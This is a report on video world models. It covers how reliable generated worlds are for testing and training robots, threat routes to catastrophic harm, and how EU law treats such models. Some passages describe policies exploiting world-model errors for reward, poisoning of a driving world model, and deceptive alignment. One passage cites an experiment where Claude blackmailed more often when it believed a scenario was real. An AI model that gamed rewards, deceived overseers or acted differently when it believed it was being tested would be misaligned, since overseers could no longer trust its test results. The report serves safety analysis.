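A world model may also add little when an agent already has other help. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports this for agents that have tutorials for their tasks. Generated screens could still be useful for practicing on services that developers cannot copy, such as a bank's website, where practice on live accounts would carry the risks Yang describes. For now, the measured gains from practice in generated video come from games, robots and simulated driving.

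## How reliable are generated worlds for training and testing agents?

Developers also use video world models to test robots, partly because real tests are slow. Ma, Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark appears below, cite an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 robot trials. Before running real trials, a developer with eight versions of a policy wants to know which is best and whether any is dangerous. A generated world can help answer these questions only if its errors don't change the answers.

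### Testing robot policies inside Veo

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) fine-tuned the company's video generator, Veo 2, on robot recordings. The model took a camera image and a series of robot poses and generated the views from the robot's four cameras. A policy then ran inside the model for eight seconds, choosing its actions from the generated frames, and people marked each video as a success or a failure. The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five two-armed tasks, such as putting grapes in one compartment of a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. It also ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots to check the model's predictions in this and later experiments.

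The model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were too low. A developer could have used it to pick the best version but not to predict how often that version would succeed.

The team then edited the starting images to show unfamiliar scenes, with a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object to handle, and built matching real scenes. For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. The team also measured how well the model ranked the changes by difficulty. For each change, it found the largest real gap in success between that change and any other that the model had put in the wrong order. These gaps averaged 0.06, or about six percentage points, where 0 would mean a perfect ranking. The model correctly predicted that new objects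 would be the hardest change and soft toys the easiest. It was less useful for comparing policies on new objects, because all of them did badly.

The generated videos also helped explain failures. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar banana.

The team used the same system to look for dangerous behaviour. They generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, in which nobody could tell from the first image whether the robot would act safely. In one, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way. The method can therefore find real problems without endangering anyone, but these examples don't show how many problems it misses.

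The system had trouble with contact, especially with small objects. When the gripper touched one object, another sometimes appeared from nowhere. Eight seconds is also too short for most household jobs.

### Worlds in which too much succeeds

Veo's predictions were too pessimistic, but most of the other models that researchers have checked are too optimistic. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, built a benchmark that pairs real robot episodes with generated versions, and more than 100 teams entered a public challenge based on it. People scored long rollouts, assembled from 324,000 generated segments, on a scale from 0 to 3, in effect giving two points for reaching the same outcome as the real robot and one for realistic images and motion. Models from the challenge often overestimated how well policies would do. The group's own GigaWorld-1 model came much closer to the real success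 rates, although the group still lists optimism about failures that involve contact as an unsolved problem. The model's headline improvement of 14.9% is in an average of six automatic video measures, not in the accuracy of predicted success rates.

Some common measures of video quality were misleading. Models with steadier backgrounds tended to get lower scores from people (a correlation of −0.45), because a frozen video has a perfectly steady background but doesn't respond to any action. The consistency of objects' appearance matched people's scores much better (a correlation of 0.88), though part of that agreement is automatic because one of the three points was for visual quality.

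*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "optimism bias" for a model's tendency to show success after an action that should fail. It tests for this by altering successful robot actions so that, for example, the gripper lets go too early or holds too weakly. Across 12 versions of robot world models and video generators, scores for showing the resulting failures ranged from 12.8 to 87.2 out of 100. Further training on recordings of a humanoid robot raised one model's task-completion score from 14 to 92 but lowered its score for showing failures from 48.7 to 23.1. A version seven times larger scored even lower on failures, at 12.8.

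The likely cause is that robot datasets contain mostly successes. If nearly every recording of a gripper beside a cup ends with the gripper lifting the cup, a model can predict most recordings well while making little use of the command.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested whether the right data could stop world models from predicting success for actions that fail. They altered successful actions and ran them in a simulator to confirm which ones failed. Nvidia's released Cosmos Policy model rated about 80% of 484 confirmed failures as more likely than not to succeed. Its average ratings for failed and successful actions were almost identical, so they barely distinguished one from the other. Further training on the altered actions, both failed and successful, cut the 80% to between 30% and 43% in four separate runs. For a different world model, tested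 on a real robot arm, the share of failures it predicted would look like successes fell from 90% to 33%.

A low rate of missed failures can be misleading. On another set of tasks, the Cosmos model wrongly passed only 2.5% of failures because it rejected almost everything, including more than 99% of successes.

Optimism makes good and bad policies harder to tell apart. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted and actual success for four policies on three tasks, each at two levels of difficulty. For the baseline world model, the line of best fit was

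predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

A policy with an actual success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 18% of the time, while one with an actual rate of 90% would appear to succeed 91% of the time. Training the world model to distinguish the effects of different actions reduced its average error from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. Liu and colleagues also found that uncorrected world models overrated weak policies the most. Both comparisons took actual success rates from a conventional simulator, so neither measures agreement with real robots.

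Reducing a world model's computation can also change how it ranks policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a test of three robot policies inside five world models. With only two noise-removal steps per prediction, some of the world models still ranked the policies in their real order, but others no longer did. A developer who validates a slow version of an evaluator would therefore need to validate the fast version separately.

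### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a world model has a 2% chance of making a serious error at each step, such as losing track of the cup. If errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, the chance that a 50-step rollout has no serious error is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So only about 36% of rollouts remain intact. With an error rate of 0.5% per step, the figure would be 78%.

Prediction errors matter less in planning than in testing, because the planner returns to a real camera frame after each move. At the 2% error rate, about 90% of its five-step predictions would be free of errors. A test of a whole task has no real frames after the first to correct the predictions. In Ma and colleagues' 40-second rollouts, the accuracy of Wan 2.2's images fell from 14.4 decibels in the first eight seconds to 10.1 in the last eight (higher is better). Giving the smaller Wan 2.1 a memory of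 the first frame and of earlier motion raised its accuracy in the last eight seconds from 13.4 to 17.4 decibels.

A standard result in reinforcement-learning theory, the simulation lemma, limits how far such errors can distort a prediction. Take a task of H steps that ends in success or failure. Suppose that, for every situation and action, the model's probability for any possible next event differs from the true probability by at most ε. Then, for any fixed policy,

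|predicted success rate − real success rate| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

The proof pairs each generated rollout with a real one. At each step, the two can be made to match with probability at least 1 − ε, and their outcomes can differ only if they stop matching at some point. With ε = 0.02 and H = 50, the predicted success rate could be wrong by up to 64 percentage points. If the agent collects rewards throughout the task, the bound on the error in its total reward grows roughly with the square of the task's length, because an early mistake can affect every later reward.

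The lemma also covers choosing between policies. The policy that performs best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the limit.

This limit is a worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller. A world model's mistake in a tablecloth's pattern counts towards ε even though it has no effect on lifting a cup. This helps explain how Veo could make visible mistakes and still rank policies well.

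The lemma is hard to apply because ε must bound the model's error in every situation the policy could reach. A benchmark usually measures average error over recorded situations, and training leads the policy into new ones. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy visits. World-VLA-Loop, which trains robots in imagination, addresses this by adding the updated policy's attempts to the world model's training data.

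### Why optimisation finds the errors

Errors become more harmful when a program searches for the best prediction. Suppose a planner scores 200 plans that all have a 50% chance of success, and the world model's estimates have independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The largest of the 200 errors is about 0.27 on average, so the plan with the highest estimate, which the planner picks, appears to have about a 77% chance of success. The average overestimate would be 0.15 with ten plans and 0.32 with 1,000.

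This does no harm in the example, because every plan is equally good. In practice, a world model is likely to make its largest errors on strange plans unlike anything in its training data. Some of those errors will make a plan look better than it is, and a wide search is likely to find such plans. Wang and colleagues warn in their safety survey that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically.

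Training a policy in a world model can make this worse. *RENEW* (2026) describes "model exploitation", in which a policy discovers events that the world model predicts wrongly and uses them to earn high rewards that it would not get in the real environment. If generated cups jump into the gripper whenever it closes nearby, the policy earns a reward for closing early and learns to do so every time. Generating more rollouts would not average this error out, because it is always in the same direction. *HaWMPO* (2026) proposes a detector that scores how far a generated rollout departs from plausible behaviour, so that the training program can limit how much bad rollouts influence the policy.

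Training a new policy involves much more searching than ranking a few finished ones. A world model that passes a ranking test, as Veo did, may therefore still be unsafe to optimise against.

### What the physics benchmarks show

A developer might hope to screen out bad world models with a general test of physical realism. WorldModelBench has 350 test cases and gives up to three points for following instructions, two for common sense (mainly the quality of the frames and motion) and five for obeying physics. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), published in June, gives these scores:

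| Model | Instructions (of 3) | Common sense (of 2) | Physics (of 5) | Total (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.6 | 2.50 | 1.94 | 4.83 | 9.27 |
| Veo 3 | 2.52 | 1.93 | 4.80 | 9.25 |
| Cosmos | 2.14 | 1.94 | 4.86 | 8.94 |
| Sora 2 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 4.84 | 8.93 |
| Kling 2.6 | 1.59 | 1.97 | 5.00 | 8.55 |

Qwen-RobotWorld itself scored 8.99. In October, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reported 8.13 for Nvidia's newer Cosmos 3 Nano and 8.83 with an added module designed to make its predictions more physically plausible. Small differences between the two sets of scores mean little because different teams ran the tests.

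The physics scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models. Kling 2.6 has a perfect physics score but the worst score for following instructions. That would be a serious weakness in a world model, because a video of the wrong action is useless to a planner even if its physics is flawless.

Newer benchmarks are harder. *PVBench* (2026) measures the motion of individual objects in videos from six generators. The generators scored markedly lower on physics than on image quality or matching the prompt, and were weak on mechanics and conservation laws. Seedance 2.5 did best overall, followed by MiniMax H3. *RigidBench* (2026) compares generated videos with reference motion. Of eight models, Wan 2.2 produced the frames most similar to the reference, but two versions of Seedance 2.0 produced the most accurate object motion, even though their frames were the least similar.

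*Principia* (2026) tests whether generated scenes keep the relationships that physical laws require, such as two balls landing together when dropped together from the same height. Video generators often broke these relationships. Among the AI models that might serve as judges, the best told physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones 67% of the time, and most performed near chance. AI judges do better when they only have to recognise the outcome of a task. After special training, Ma and colleagues' judge gave the same score as people on 88% of more than 5,000 videos.

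None of these tests shows whether a robot can use the predictions. *WorldArena* (2026) tests both video quality and usefulness for tasks such as generating training data and planning actions. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a real two-armed robot. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 produced the best-looking video, but specialised robot models were more than three times as accurate at predicting the robot arm's path.

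The usefulness tests covered a different set of models, and the real robot performed poorly. With Wan 2.2 as the planner, the robot poured water in 10% of attempts and never wiped a table. The best model for pouring succeeded 30% of the time, and the best for wiping succeeded 50% of the time but never poured successfully. Success in simulation was only weakly related to success on the real robot. The exact percentages are uncertain because each condition had 10 to 20 trials, but they don't support using a high video-quality score as evidence that a world model is fit for robots.

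### When one model both trains and certifies

In their Stanford brief, Zhang and colleagues describe a circular test, in which a developer uses the same learned model to train a system and to judge it. They compare this to "teaching to a flawed test". In their example, a world model understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in it may learn to drive too fast, and the same model will then score the car well.

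Suppose a car needs 60 metres to stop on a certain wet road, but the world model predicts 40. The car learns to leave a gap of 45 metres and passes every simulated test. More tests in the same model would make the developer more confident without revealing that the gap is 15 metres too short.

Two world models are not necessarily independent. Wang and colleagues point out that shared data and representations can make different parts of a system fail together. GigaWorld-1 and the robot controllers DreamZero, OpenWAM and Video Prediction Policy 2 are all built on Wan. If an assessor tested one of those controllers in GigaWorld-1, both might have inherited the same error about how a wet cup slides.

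Outsiders may struggle to test a system without relying on its vendor. A public agency that buys a self-driving shuttle needs to test it in rare and dangerous situations, usually in simulation. Zhang and colleagues note that the most useful simulator often belongs to the vendor, because it depends on private details of the vehicle's sensors and known faults. They conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model for safety-critical use, and they recommend real-world validation and independent control of the test conditions.

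The Veo study's real-world validation trials provide good evidence about eight related policies on five tasks, but the results may not apply to a policy that trained inside Veo and learned to exploit its errors.

### Weaker agents or more dangerous ones?

An agent that plans or trains with bad predictions should gain less from them, so these errors could be reassuring. Jin and colleagues measured this by training policies in seven world models and testing them in the simulator that the world models imitated. On a bell-pressing task, the best world model raised success from 44% to 75%, while training in the simulator itself raised it to 87%. On a bottle task, the best world model raised success from 55% to 71%, and the simulator raised it to 79%. Training in a world model therefore gave up to about 70% of the gain from training in the simulator. These results are somewhat inflated because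 they come from the best point in each training run. On a real robot, two of the policies made 25% and 30% progress at lifting a bottle, compared with 10% before the extra training.

A policy may also learn a dangerous habit from errors in a generated world, and testing in the same world may not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the same mistake could spread unnoticed to many robots if they all trained in one popular model.

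A world model can be accurate enough to train a useful robot but far too inaccurate to show that the robot is safe. In training, the model helps if better actions usually score higher. To certify that a robot causes an injury in fewer than one task in 1,000, the model's predictions would need to be accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The improved model in *DreamTrue* had an average error of seven points. Current models seem to be useful for training but not for this kind of certification. In the real-robot comparison by Sharma and colleagues, practice in a video model more than doubled average success, but nobody would rely on that model to estimate how often rare accidents happen.

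Current errors in generated worlds are a reason to expect less uplift to autonomy risk today. They are a weak reason to exempt world models from autonomy evaluations permanently, because Xu and colleagues halved one kind of error by adding better data, without changing the model's design. The errors themselves mostly create a risk of accidents, but they would also add to autonomy risk if developers relied on generated worlds to decide whether an agent was safe to leave unsupervised.

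### Predicting a collision before the robot moves

Imperfect predictions can still prevent accidents if a robot uses them to reject dangerous actions. WAtcher, the controller by Shan and colleagues that backs away from risky actions, does this with a module called Safe-Guard. Safe-Guard checks the current camera views, the planned commands and the predicted images of the outcome for collisions, dropped objects and dangers that depend on meaning, such as a knife moving towards a hand.

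In 60 staged situations designed to cause an accident, a real robot arm had 43 accidents without Safe-Guard and six with it. Adapting the module to this robot took only 258 examples checked by people. On 300 held-out questions about whether a planned movement was hazardous, Safe-Guard scored 94.2%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison favours Safe-Guard because the general-purpose models had no training examples and did not see the predicted images.

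Safe-Guard avoids part of the circular test because its training labels come from the outcomes of movements the simulated or real robot carried out, not from the video model's predictions. But it still gets its predicted images from the controller's own video network. If that network cannot predict a cup slipping, Safe-Guard has to detect the danger from the current view and the commands alone.

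## How could a video world model contribute to catastrophic harm?

A video world model has no goals and does nothing until a person or another system queries it. Sceptics of testing such models for autonomy risk reasonably start from this point, and the planning systems described earlier support it, since people supplied the goal in each one. But a component without goals can still matter a great deal, as missile guidance chips do, and governments restrict the export of those chips.

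It helps to ask what a world model adds to a system that already has a goal, and what else that system would need to cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic harm here means deaths or damage on the scale of a war or a national disaster, or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Four routes are plausible enough to examine: cheaper and more capable autonomous weapons, robots that free an AI system from depending on people, faster AI development, and the same flaw in many machines.

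### Autonomous weapons

In their Stanford brief, Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that guides aid through a disaster zone could also guide a weapon through it. They expect world models to make drones cheaper and more adaptable, which could help less wealthy armed forces catch up. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, notes that military drones rely heavily on satellite navigation and have only crude fallbacks when an enemy jams the signal. A world model might let a drone navigate with only its own sensors. Neither publication tests its claims about these effects.

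Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a civilian system of this kind in *ImagineUAV*. They fine-tuned a small version of the open Wan generator on recorded drone flights. The model takes a camera frame and an instruction, such as "fly over the pond ahead and stop in front of the tree", and generates the video that the drone would record if it followed the instruction. A second network recovers the drone's movements from the video, and a conventional planner turns them into a path that avoids obstacles.

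In simulation, the system succeeded in 70.9% of flights, only about five percentage points more than vision-language-action models (VLAs), which scored in the mid-60s. When the video generator had not been trained on flight instructions, the success rate fell to 40.2%, which suggests that a downloaded video model would fly a drone poorly until someone adapted it. On a real quadcopter, a faster version of the system completed 13 of 20 flights.

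The hardware was a bigger obstacle. The drone sent its camera images to a powerful graphics card on the ground, which took 6.2 seconds to plan 5.4 seconds of flight. The same work took about 21 seconds on the kind of embedded computer that robots carry. The system therefore depended on a link to a computer on the ground, which a drone in Tran's scenario would probably lose.

Other kinds of world model are faster. The survey *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes one that plans a flight path in 18 milliseconds on small onboard hardware because it skips generating the video. The survey also describes AirDreamer, which learned to navigate inside its world model and then flew in the real world without further tuning. It learned to reverse out of dead ends as well.

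There are good reasons to doubt that any of this will soon transform warfare. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that general-purpose AI cannot yet match human drone operators. Small models are fast but cannot handle many complex decisions, while large ones are too slow and have not been shown to be reliable. GovAI expects that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years, and even then they might not work in combat. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* also finds that drone autonomy still requires significant involvement from pilots. However, a small world model that handled only navigation might be easier to deploy.

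Armed forces also have other ways to train drones. Enabled Intelligence, a data company, plans to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine, according to Hale (2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). Ukraine has also opened its battlefield data to British companies (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). In June, Aechelon (2026), which makes physics-based simulations, announced that the defence company Shield AI had bought it. Shield AI's Hivemind software had already piloted 26 classes of vehicle, including F-16s, according to ASDNews (2026, *Shield AI to Acquire Software Simulation Company Aechelon*).

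A video world model would help a well-funded military only if it improved on the real footage and good conventional simulators the military already has. It might add more for a group that has neither, although that group would still need flight recordings to adapt it. A developer could also use real footage to train a world model, so the two are not strictly alternatives.

Weapons can become more autonomous without video models. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target using a map that a person had drawn. This is evidence of progress in weapon autonomy, but not evidence that a world model contributed to it.

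Tran also suggests that a general world model could help less advanced states develop weapons by reducing their dependence on test sites and specialist simulation software. This is much more speculative, because existing weapons simulators draw on decades of test data that a model trained on web video would not have. Tran accepts that designers would still need real tests, and cites a benchmark on which the realism of generated videos was essentially unrelated to their physical accuracy.

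### Why testing the finished weapon may not be enough

Testing the finished drone instead of the world model is a good approach for a buyer with test ranges and the authority to reject what it buys, but it still leaves gaps. According to Tran, the Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled systems requires trials under adversarial conditions but does not address whether the simulated world in which a system trained was trustworthy. Steckler (2026) warns that severely cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and lower the threshold for conflict.

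The answer is much weaker when the builder is unknown. Anyone can download Wan, and a militia that fine-tuned it would have no obligation to test the result or tell anyone about it. The developer also cannot recall the weights once they are released. A developer that wants to know how much its model would help such a builder has to find out before release, when the finished drone may not exist.

A drone that destroys the target its commander chose may do terrible damage, but this is not an autonomy risk because the drone remains under human control. The connection to autonomy risk is stronger if opposing forces let their machines respond to each other with little supervision. Zhang and colleagues warn that neither side would know when the other's machines hand decisions back to people, because both would keep this secret. One side might then mistake an automatic manoeuvre for a deliberate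 attack. Better world models could contribute by making armed forces more willing to leave machines unsupervised, but this is a forecast about commanders' behaviour, which a drone benchmark can't test.

### Robots that could replace human labour

Today, an AI system acting against human wishes would depend on people. Data centres need technicians to replace failed parts, power stations need crews, and chip factories need thousands of skilled workers. If those people stopped working, the system would eventually stop too. General-purpose robots could remove this dependence by doing the work.

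A video world model would contribute some of the robots' skill. As earlier sections described, controllers that start from video generators can attempt tasks absent from their robot training, and practice in generated worlds can improve them. But these are tasks like untying shoelaces and putting cans in a basket. DreamZero completed fewer than a quarter of unfamiliar tasks on one robot arm, and Zhang and colleagues observe that most robot demonstrations are still short, narrow tasks in controlled labs. Repairing a cooling system, by contrast, takes hours and requires precise work in cramped spaces, where mistakes have serious consequences.

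The rest of the route requires much more than skilled robots, and a better video model helps only with their skill. An AI system whose aims conflict with its owners' would have to gain and keep control of a large number of robots. The robots would need spare parts, electricity and some way to repair each other, and people would have to fail to disconnect them.

Robots are also slow to build because they need motors, batteries and a factory, whereas thousands of copies of a language model can be running within hours. An AI system that needed physical help might find it easier to pay or deceive people. These are strong reasons to think that the first loss of control over an AI system will not come through robots.

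The slowness of manufacturing is less reassuring once many robots are already in use for ordinary reasons. Suppose a country has a million humanoid robots that can only move boxes. If their maker develops a controller that can also repair machinery, it could send the controller to all of them as a software update. Video models help supply such skills, and existing robots can gain them without any new manufacturing. The warning time could therefore be shorter than the time it takes to build a robot workforce.

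### Faster AI development

The leading concerns about autonomy involve software. Frontier safety frameworks focus on AI research and hacking, and language-model agents are already strong at this kind of work without a video model's help. Coding tasks are excellent training material because a computer can run an agent's code with little compute and check whether it works. A generated video of a computer screen would be a poor substitute for running the code.

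Yang makes the best case that learned simulators could still speed up AI research. Agents have become superhuman in areas like board games and competitive programming, where trials are quick and inexpensive, but have lagged in areas like machine-learning engineering, where each trial is slow or expensive.

Slow trials do more than make the agent wait. In large-scale training, many copies of an agent act at once while a central program keeps updating the policy. By the time a slow result arrives, the policy has changed, so the program weights the result by a ratio:

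new policy's probability of the action / old policy's probability of the action

If each update raises that probability by 5%, the ratio reaches about 11.5 after 50 updates. A few late results can then dominate the learning. Programs usually cap the ratio to prevent this, but may learn almost nothing from those results. A simulator that predicted the outcome in seconds would avoid the delay.

However, Yang's example of such a simulator is a language model that estimates how well a machine-learning solution will perform without running it. This example supports the idea that learned simulators could speed up AI research, but not that video generators could. The argument about hacking has a similar limitation. Tran argues that world models trained on industrial data could make it easier to cause physical damage through hacked equipment, but these models would learn mainly from sensor readings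 rather than ordinary video.

Video models could also contribute indirectly if practice in generated worlds taught agents general abilities, such as exploring efficiently or recovering from a failed plan, that carried over to software. Google DeepMind's hopes for Genie as a route to AGI seem to depend on this kind of transfer. The SIMA 2 experiment showed that skills can carry over from generated streets to generated countryside, but the test tasks were mainly navigation, which is very far from writing better training code.

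The worlds these models generate will probably keep improving. Yang trained video world models with between 600 million and 8 billion parameters on robot and human data, and their prediction error during training fell with every increase in size. Lower prediction error is only indirect evidence that the worlds are better for training, because some video models have scored well and still failed on real robots.

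If generated worlds did speed up AI development, the effect would begin inside a company. A laboratory could train agents in an unreleased world model for months, and outsiders might see only its next language model. OpenAI closed Sora but continued its research on world simulation, which shows that such work can continue after a public product ends. Testing only at release would be too late to detect this use, and the agent's test results would not show how much the generated worlds had contributed. The lack of a published example is therefore weaker evidence here than it is for robots, whose developers publish many of their results.

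### One flaw in many machines

A flawed world model can cause harm even if every machine has harmless goals and every operator means well. For example, robots that train in one popular world model could all learn the same mistake, as described in the last section. The objection that a predictor has no goals therefore doesn't apply to this kind of harm.

Suppose 10,000 delivery robots each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one robot will fail each day, and the emergency services can cope. Now suppose that all the robots learned the same wrong lesson about ice, and that the conditions that expose it occur on one day in 10,000. The long-run average is still one failure a day, but all 10,000 robots fail on the same day, and safety statistics collected before then would show none of these failures.

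A policy can pick up errors from the world it trained in and keep them afterwards. Wang and colleagues explain that such errors can escape notice because a model may track everything it needs to predict whether a task will succeed while losing details that matter only for safety. For example, a generated warehouse could teach a robot to deliver boxes perfectly but leave out the person who might step out from behind a shelf.

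Someone could also introduce a flaw deliberately. Tran describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers corrupted the output of a driving world model. Evaluators judged up to 55% of the targeted attempts successful, yet the videos still looked normal. Training on the corrupted videos made driving plans about 20% worse. This shows that damage can pass from a world model to a system that learns from it, although the experiment did not involve a fleet of cars.

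A catastrophe would require many machines to have trained in the same flawed simulation, do work on which people's lives depend, and meet the same trigger before anyone could withdraw them. Manufacturers make this less likely by adding their own data, testing on real roads and releasing updates in stages, so a shared flaw should first show up as a few small accidents. These precautions are less effective for rare conditions, which developers most want to simulate. They are also less effective if manufacturers use the same world model to decide whether a machine is ready.

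The existing examples are small or supervised. The driver-assistance company comma ships software trained in a generated simulation, but human drivers remain responsible for the cars. Several robot controllers are built on the video model Wan, but they are research systems. Even a large failure shared by many machines would be an industrial accident rather than an autonomy risk, unless people had stopped supervising the machines because the machines performed well in a flawed simulation.

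### Do better world models make agents harder to align?

Some researchers argue that a world model also makes an agent more dangerous by helping it foresee the consequences of its actions. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, writes that agents with world models are more capable of three kinds of misbehaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs elsewhere. In deceptive alignment, it behaves well because it expects to benefit from appearing to share its developers' goals. In reward hacking, it finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

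Better predictions help an agent pursue its goals, including bad ones. Deception is the clearest example. An agent that can predict how an overseer will react to two actions can choose the one that hides its purpose, whereas an agent without that foresight would have to discover such an action by accident.

Parmar's experiments test something else. They measure how far a disturbance in the first observation spreads through a world model's later predictions. The measure is

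amplification = error in a model with memory / error in a model without memory

In one small model, the amplification of a disturbance after one step was 2.26, and extra training reduced the effect by 59.5%. In a model with a different design, the amplification was 0.65, so memory dampened the disturbance. These findings about robustness are useful, but the experiments gave no agent a chance to deceive anyone. To test the alignment claim, researchers would need to compare agents that differed only in the quality of their world models.

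Tran raises the related possibility that an agent with a good model of reality would be better at recognising tests. In an Anthropic experiment that Tran cites, the language model Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of cases when it concluded that a scenario was real, but in 6.5% when it concluded it was being tested. This is evidence that behaviour can differ greatly with beliefs about testing, but the experiment involved text-based agents and did not vary the quality of a world model. Tran says only that a good world model "might" make the problem worse.

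A video world model that predicts how objects move adds little to an agent's ability to deceive an overseer, because deception requires knowledge of people, rules and monitoring, and a language model already has plenty of that. It could still help an agent distinguish a test in a generated world from a real room, since generated objects sometimes vanish or pass through each other. An agent that had experienced both settings might learn to behave differently in each, even without any intention to deceive.

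Foresight can also make an agent safer. A robot that predicts a collision can stop, and a supervisor can inspect a predicted video before approving an action. Abstract world models help supervisors less because people cannot read their predictions directly. Parmar also treats alignment as a concern mainly for world models used in a decision loop, not for generators such as Sora used offline. On present evidence, the alignment claim is a reason to study agents that plan with world models, but it does not show that a better video generator makes an agent less trustworthy.

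### Which routes have support?

No experiment has tested any of the four routes all the way to catastrophic harm, so the judgements below are about the steps leading to it.

| Route | Judgement | Evidence that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Supported now for modest gains in drone capability; conditional for catastrophic harm | A drone that plans on board at flight speed and clearly outperforms one trained on real footage or in ordinary simulators |
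| One flaw in many machines | Conditional on widespread use of the same world model for training or certification | The same failure in machines from several manufacturers, traced to one generated world |
| Faster AI development | Conditional for learned simulators in general; speculative for video models | An agent that becomes better at AI research after practising in generated video |
| Robots that replace human labour | Speculative | Robots that maintain complex equipment for weeks without human help |

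The sceptics are right that the uplift is small at present. It was a few percentage points in the drone experiment and may be close to zero for software work. Their case is weaker as a forecast, especially for shared failures, because companies can adopt a common world model much faster than they can build a robot workforce. Harm from shared failures also requires no breakthrough in capability, since a mediocre world model would be enough if many manufacturers trusted it.

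## What do laws and technical standards require of models used as components?

All four routes to harm in the last section involve a video model as one part of a larger system. The main laws on advanced AI focus on the model itself, and base a developer's duties mostly on how much computing went into training it and how general it is. Engineers who test products in simulators follow an older approach, in which they judge whether a tool is acceptable for each job separately.

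To compare the rules, suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion a year trains a video model, Model V, using 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training would take about 4.9 million processor-hours on Nvidia B200 processors running at half their top speed, and would cost about $25 million at $5 per processor-hour. Model V makes clips from text prompts, and the company also sells robot makers a version that takes motor commands. The company offers both versions in the EU, California and New York.

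### When the EU treats a video model as general-purpose

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The Act defines these models as having "significant generality" and being competent at a wide range of tasks. Because these criteria are hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simpler indicator. A model normally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

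Model V qualifies, with 200 times the required compute. The Commission accepted that video models usually have a narrower range of abilities than language models, which can reason and store knowledge in words. It included text-to-video models because they can produce such varied visual content, and its reasoning did not involve their usefulness to robots.

The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP specifically to play video games and another trained specifically to model weather or physical systems. A world model that takes camera frames and motor commands, with no text prompt, closely resembles the second example. Oddly, such a model would fail the indicator even if a rival trained it from scratch with as much compute as Model V. V-JEPA 2-AC, which outputs abstract summaries, would fail it too. The Commission could still count either model as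 general-purpose if the model proved competent at a wide range of tasks, but it expects such cases to be exceptional.

The robot version of Model V is still regulated. The Commission treats whatever a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the company does not create a second model by adding motor commands.

A provider's basic duties are to keep technical documentation, tell downstream builders about the model's capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties requires a test for autonomy risk. The information for downstream builders could help a robot maker, but providers of free, open-source models do not have to supply it unless the model poses systemic risk. That exemption could cover openly released generators such as Wan, the base of several robot controllers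 described earlier.

### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Model V was trained with twice that amount. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

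The company can contest the presumption by arguing that Model V is not among the most advanced models. It would have a good case, since Model V cannot write code, while the best language models can complete long software projects. The company would bear the burden of proof, and its duties would continue while the Commission decided. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption.

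The Commission advises companies to support such a case with details of the model's architecture, inputs and outputs, and "expected tool use", which concerns the tools the model will operate. For a video model, it would be more revealing to know which agents will use it as a tool, but the list does not mention this.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can access and its commercial reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This provision comes closest to addressing the worry that one flawed world model could spread through many machines, but the threshold is based on customers rather than machines, so a simulator with 50 customers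 could be used to train a million robots without triggering the presumption.

### Companies that build on the model

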